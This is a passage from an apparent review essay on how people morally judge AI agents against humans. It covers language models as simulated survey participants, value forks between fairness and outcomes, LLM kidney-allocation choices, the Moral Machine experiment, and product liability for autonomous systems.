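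A more revealing test would have participants choose between "Jarvis understood that the water would be polluted" and "Jarvis had data about pollution but didn't understand it". If most chose the second for the robot and the first for the employee, there would be a real difference that the equal ratings of knowledge don't show.

### Can a language model stand in for participants?

Researchers could cheaply test hundreds of vignettes in dozens of countries by using a language model to simulate participants. They would describe a person to the model, add a vignette and ask for that person's ratings. The idea gained support when Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's and found a correlation of 0.95.

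That could happen because the model predicts moral judgements well, or because it learned from text containing the same or similar scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tried to separate these explanations. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios to greatly alter their meaning. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

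| Change in the scenario | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

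The correlation between people's ratings and each model's was 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios and 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones. Rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. It changed the ratings of Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, by 1.25 points, and Centaur did no better than the model it was based on.

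All four models are old and far weaker than today's, which may well distinguish "shaming" from "shaving". But fixing such errors wouldn't solve the main problem for research on AI agents. A high correlation shows that a model ranks acts from kind to cruel much as people do. People's judgments of a human and an AI doing the same act differ far less than their judgments of kind and cruel acts, so a model could rank every story correctly and still get every human–AI difference wrong.

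A newer model may also have been trained on the published experiments. If it predicts that people blame a robot more for doing nothing, it could be repeating Malle and coworkers' finding rather than providing new evidence for it. Researchers could rule this out only by running the experiment with people, which the simulation was meant to replace.

Using language models to simulate human participants is least reliable for populations with the least human data. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that language models overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. A simulated Nigerian sample might therefore reflect the model's training data more than the views of Nigerians. Language models are still useful for drafting stories and spotting ambiguous wording before a study with human participants begins.

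### A study that could settle the main disputes

A better study could use 20 stories for each of the main situations (gambles, accidents, offensive content, discrimination and life-or-death dilemmas). Each participant would read one story from each set, in random order, and all of their stories would involve the same kind of agent. Comparing judgments of a story when it came first with judgments of it when it came later would show whether earlier stories had affected later answers.

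A study should compare judgments of an AI, a human with the authority to decide, and a human without it, such as a hospital porter. This would show whether people object to machines in particular or to anyone who lacks authority.

Half of the participants would also learn what the agent knew and wanted. If people judge machines differently because they can't imagine a machine's reasons, this information should shrink the gap in every situation, including discrimination. All participants would rate wrongness, blame and whether this agent should have been the one to decide, to show which of these judgements the information changes.

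The study should draw random samples from the public in countries such as Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Ratings are hard to compare between countries because some people use higher numbers for everything. Komatsu and colleagues' American participants, for example, gave about ten points more blame overall than the Japanese participants. Participants could therefore also choose which of two agents deserves more blame. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China similarly chose between pairs of AI systems with different traits.

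Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the gap between human and AI is 0.2 standard deviations wider in one country than in another. To have a 90% chance of detecting this at the usual .05 threshold, with one rating per person, researchers need about this many people for each agent in each country:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.2² ≈ 1,050

That comes to about 2,100 people per country just to compare the AI with one kind of human. Komatsu and colleagues' final American sample was 422 people, divided among four versions of the story.

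The last part would take place in a laboratory. An AI or a person would divide real money unfairly between two participants, while another group would only read about it. If those who lost money and those who read about it showed the same gap between their judgments of the AI and the human, researchers could put more trust in vignettes. If only the readers showed a gap, many existing findings would be about how people react to stories.

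## What standards for AI do these judgements imply, and should they bind?

People may condemn a driverless car for an accident that they would forgive in a human driver. This could mean they want cars held to a higher standard, which engineers should take seriously if people would stand by it on reflection. The judgement might instead reflect a bias that people would disown once they noticed it, and engineers have little reason to design a car around that. People might also be filling in facts that the description of the accident left out, in which case the best response is to provide those facts.

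### Would people stand by the judgement?

Missing information is the easiest of these to detect, because researchers can supply it and see whether the gap closes. The gap closed in Stojilović and colleagues' experiment, where people stopped blaming the self-driving car more than the taxi driver once they knew what each had wanted and foreseen. A company facing anger over an unexplained collision might therefore do better to release the car's recordings than to redesign the car.

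To separate a standard from a bias, researchers can show each participant the human and AI versions of a case side by side. When participants see that a driver and a driverless car swerved in exactly the same way to avoid a falling tree, they may rate the two alike. If so, the harsher rating the car gets when judged on its own probably doesn't reflect a standard. If they still rate the car lower and can say why, for example because its sensors should have picked up the tree sooner, the harsher rating looks more like a standard.

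Few studies come close to this test. Forstmann and Sonder's participants read about both a biased bank employee and a biased AI and were still angrier at the employee, so that gap remains when people compare the two. However, Bigman and Gray's participants gave weight to a medical AI's better success rate only when they could compare it directly with a doctor's. People who judge an AI on its own may overlook things they would care about if they saw them.

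The test can mislead, because people who see both versions may match their ratings just to look consistent, or separate them because they assume the researcher wants a difference. It can also fail to remove prejudice, since someone who simply dislikes robots will still dislike them after reading both stories. It therefore helps to check whether people apply their reasons consistently. Someone who objects to an AI doctor because it can't explain its decisions should also object to a human doctor who can't, and should drop that objection to an AI that can.

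Another check is to hide from people how a rule would affect them. Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* describes five studies, with 2,508 participants, that used the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that could help members of a group. Those who didn't know whether they would be well or badly off were more likely to want it to help the worst-off, and to keep to their choice after finding out.

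Designers often skip such checks. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that efforts to align AI with human values tend to assume that people's preferences are their values.

### Fair chances or better outcomes

A value fork, where people want an AI to act differently from a human, may be a considered standard because it seems to reflect a view about machines in particular. In *Value Forks* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Markus Kneer gives the example of preferring a human to follow moral rules and an AI to produce the greatest total benefit. Kneer separates the question of whether ordinary people want this from whether they would be right to.

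Kneer and Viehoff's own experiments on scarce resources, published in 2025 as *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment*, suggest the opposite. As Chen and Xie report, people more often wanted the AI than the human to put fairness first.

Fairness in such cases often means giving people with equal claims an equal chance. *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) shows that people value this even when no AI is involved. In one experiment, 309 people chose between saving one endangered person, saving another and also giving a third party an extra benefit, or flipping a coin to decide. When the extra benefit was relief from a mild headache, 65.4% flipped the coin. When it was larger, 36.6% did, and 58.8% chose the option with the extra benefit.

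Other participants had to send a single ambulance to one of two accidents. In both, the driver would be left paraplegic without treatment, but the second accident also involved another injury:

| Extra injury at the second accident | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Another person bruises an ankle | About half flipped a coin |
| Another person loses a finger | About 60% sent the ambulance there, and about a third flipped a coin |
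| The same driver also loses a finger | Nearly everyone sent the ambulance there |

People therefore give up a small benefit for the sake of fairness, but not a large one, rather than always maximising benefit or always drawing lots. If Kneer and Viehoff's result holds up, people may want an AI to give up somewhat larger benefits than a human would.

It is reasonable to want an AI to flip a coin between patients, because a hospital's software could make the same kind of decision thousands of times. Even a slight preference for better outcomes would then turn away the same sort of patient every time, whereas different doctors would decide differently. But people may instead prefer a coin because they doubt that an AI can measure benefits properly. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the estimates are reliable. If the value fork then disappeared, it would have been a reaction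 to missing information.

### Who gets the kidney?

Language models seem to do the opposite of what this value fork would call for. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked several models to choose between two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney but differed in age, number of dependants, health and drinking habits. It then compared the models' answers with those that hundreds of people without specified medical training had given in earlier studies.

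Fetzer (2026), in an article also called *Who gets the kidney?*, reports that the models often focused on one trait, such as drinking, where people balanced several. The models also almost never chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered that option. A model could look well aligned with people in clear cases and still differ sharply from them in contested ones.

A difference from lay opinion doesn't prove the models wrong, since people without medical training may misjudge how much drinking matters to a transplant. The lack of coin flips is more troubling, though how much more depends on why people flip coins. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people may do it because they don't want to accept agency for the choice. If so, a hospital would have little reason to want software to do the same.

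The headache experiment suggests that people did not flip the coin only to avoid choosing. If they had, they should have flipped it about as often whatever the extra benefit was, and more often when they imagined making the decision themselves. But whether the story was in the first or the third person made no reliable difference (p = .207). So the coin flip seems to be at least partly a standard of fairness, which gives designers some reason to let a model answer that two patients have equal claims.

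Kidney allocation has also been a test case for deliberately building human morality into AI. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes a method that combines moral principles with learning from people's judgements. It lists ignorance, confusion and bias among the common sources of error in moral judgement, and a system that copied the raw judgements would copy these errors too.

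In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) presented trolley problems and similar dilemmas as legal cases and found that GPT's decisions differed markedly from people's. A judge who used such a model to gauge what the public would think fair could be badly misled.

### Forty million decisions about a car

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest attempt to collect public preferences for machine behaviour. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that was about to kill somebody and chose between two outcomes, usually by deciding whether the car should swerve. Millions of people from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million of these decisions.

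The website's scenarios randomly varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor mattered on its own. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were spared 49 percentage points more often than old ones.

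Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which included Japan and several Islamic countries, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. A carmaker that followed local opinion would have to give its cars different priorities in some countries.

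Critics object that the website made people choose between a young person and an old one, with no option to treat them equally. When Bigman and Gray later offered that option, most people took it. The strong preference for the young may therefore show only how people choose when they can't treat the two equally.

The participants were also volunteers, many of them young, educated men. The researchers accepted that their data shouldn't settle what society wants, but replied that the sample probably resembled the people most likely to use driverless cars first. This reply is weak because the cars also affect pedestrians, who don't choose whether to encounter them. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that well-intentioned efforts to fit AI to observed preferences can have hidden statistical flaws.

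Critics also object that real cars rarely know who will die, and never know anyone's social status. Members of the team answer that cars constantly make smaller trade-offs of a similar kind. A car that keeps further from a cyclist moves closer to the oncoming lane, which shifts a little risk from one person to another. Over millions of journeys, these shifts could determine who gets hurt. This is a good reason to study how cars should distribute risk, but it does little to justify the questions about fitness or status.

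The most basic objection to binding AI to public preferences is that popularity doesn't make a preference right. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between victims by personal features such as age or sex. The Moral Machine researchers argued that policymakers should know what the public thinks, without having to obey it, so that those who refuse to favour children, for instance, can be ready to explain why after a child dies.

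Schuster and Kilov are more sceptical in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They argue that where reasonable people disagree, crowdsourcing gives neither good reason to believe an AI's answer is right nor the political legitimacy to impose it. They make the same argument against training a model on people's feedback and against giving it a written constitution.

The experiment covered only self-driving cars, so it can't show whether the standards people applied are specific to machines. People might want a human driver to make the same choices.

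### Which judgement should an AI match?

Chen and Xie write that a designer could aim for what a human should do in the situation, what an AI should do in it, or what a designer should program an AI to do.

One advantage of holding AI to the human standard is that it is familiar, because centuries of law and custom have established what people expect of a driver or a nurse. But some of those expectations allow for human limits, such as excusing a driver who freezes in panic, and a self-driving car doesn't need that excuse. It is also hard to build a machine that truly shares human standards. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) considers making AIs into moral agents of this kind and warns that their values still might not match ours.

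A standard specific to AI can take those differences into account. Perhaps a machine that calculates quickly and accurately has a stronger duty to save the most lives, or perhaps some rules that bind humans presuppose a dignity or autonomy that it lacks. But somebody has to work out what the special standard is, and public opinion may be an unstable guide. Chen and Xie suggest that value forks could arise because people lose sight of the humans behind the machine. People who say a robot should act in a certain way might be shocked to learn that engineers programmed it to do so.

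Asking what the designer should program focuses on the people who can be held responsible for the choice. They have time to reflect, and they know that their decision will apply repeatedly. However, people are somewhat less willing to approve of sacrificing some people to save more when they think about the AI's programmers, so basing standards on this question could lead to more deaths. The question is also harder to apply to an AI that learned its behaviour from data.

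In the mine-train dilemma, most participants wanted the train diverted no matter which question they answered, so a designer who followed the majority would build the same robot whichever target they chose for it. The targets would conflict in practice only if most people wanted an AI to do something that most didn't want its designer to program.

If that happened, the designer's question would be the better one to ask. People who say what a robot should do without thinking about its makers are missing a relevant fact, which they are likely to learn after the first death. The public's answer to the designer's question may still be wrong, but people who answer it are at least judging a decision that somebody has to make.

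### The designer who fears a scandal

People rated the algorithm that decides how to respond to the tsunami clearly below the politician only when it gambled, so a designer who wants to avoid condemnation might program it never to gamble.

But comparing the algorithm with another algorithm would help the designer more than comparing it with the politician. An algorithm whose gamble succeeds could get less credit than a politician and still be more popular than an algorithm that let half the town drown. The main danger to the designer's reputation is a gamble that fails.

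Let *p* be the chance that a full evacuation succeeds and *k* the number of deaths that the designer would consider as bad as the scandal after a failure. The designer will gamble only if

10,000·*p* − *k*·(1 − *p*) > 5,000, or *p* > (5,000 + *k*) / (10,000 + *k*)

A designer who doesn't care about scandal (*k* = 0) will gamble whenever the odds are better than even. One who considers a scandal as bad as 5,000 deaths will gamble only when the chance of success is above two in three. If the chance is 60%, this designer will save 5,000 people for certain, even though the gamble would save 6,000 on average.

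If the gamble has a 50% chance of success, the designer's caution causes no extra deaths on average, so avoiding outrage is a harmless way to break the tie. At 60%, caution means more deaths on average. If nobody can tell in advance which half of the town the safe plan would save, each resident has a 50% chance of surviving under that plan and a 60% chance under the gamble. Someone who chose a rule from behind the veil of ignorance and cared only about surviving would choose the gamble. Residents might still prefer the safe plan because they dread losing the whole town, but that would be just as good a reason for the politician to avoid the gamble.

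Public condemnation can still be a reason for caution. If a failed evacuation made people in the next town ignore the algorithm's warnings, some of them would die, and the designer ought to take those deaths into account. The residents might also object that they never agreed to let software gamble with all their lives. The best response is to tell them the odds and ask for their agreement before the wave comes. But if the designer is only protecting a career or a company's share price, the fear of condemnation distorts the decision.

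### What a court should do with the gap

A court must decide whose conduct to judge. Hidalgo and colleagues devote the last chapter of their book to liability, and each of Chen and Xie's targets has a rough counterpart in the law.

In a negligence case, the court compares the defendant with a reasonable person. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposes that courts judge a machine by the same standard once its supplier shows that it is safer than a reasonable person. The supplier would then pay only if the machine acted worse than such a person would have. Abbott also argues that if machines become safer than people, courts should eventually compare human defendants with machines.

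Product liability is closer to the designer's question. Many American courts consider whether a different design would have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. Under this test, a self-driving car isn't defective merely because jurors find its accident more upsetting than a human driver's. Some courts instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which gives public opinion a direct role. A 2024 European directive that extends product liability to software refers to the safety that a person "is entitled to expect". This wording lets a judge decide that people expect too much or too little.

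If courts followed the judgements in the experiments, they could make manufacturers pay more than a human driver would for the same unlucky accident, which would discourage companies from making even cars that crash less often than people do. Courts could also let off employers whose software discriminates, since people see less prejudice in software than in a person who makes the same decision. A bad motive may justify a harsher punishment, but compensation is meant to repair a loss, and the loss is just as large when a machine causes it.

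Judges could use the side-by-side test for this purpose. Before jurors decide on compensation for a crash, a judge could ask them to consider what they would award if a human driver had made the same manoeuvre. Jurors who would award a different sum should then have to find a reason in the evidence, such as a sensor the manufacturer knew was faulty.
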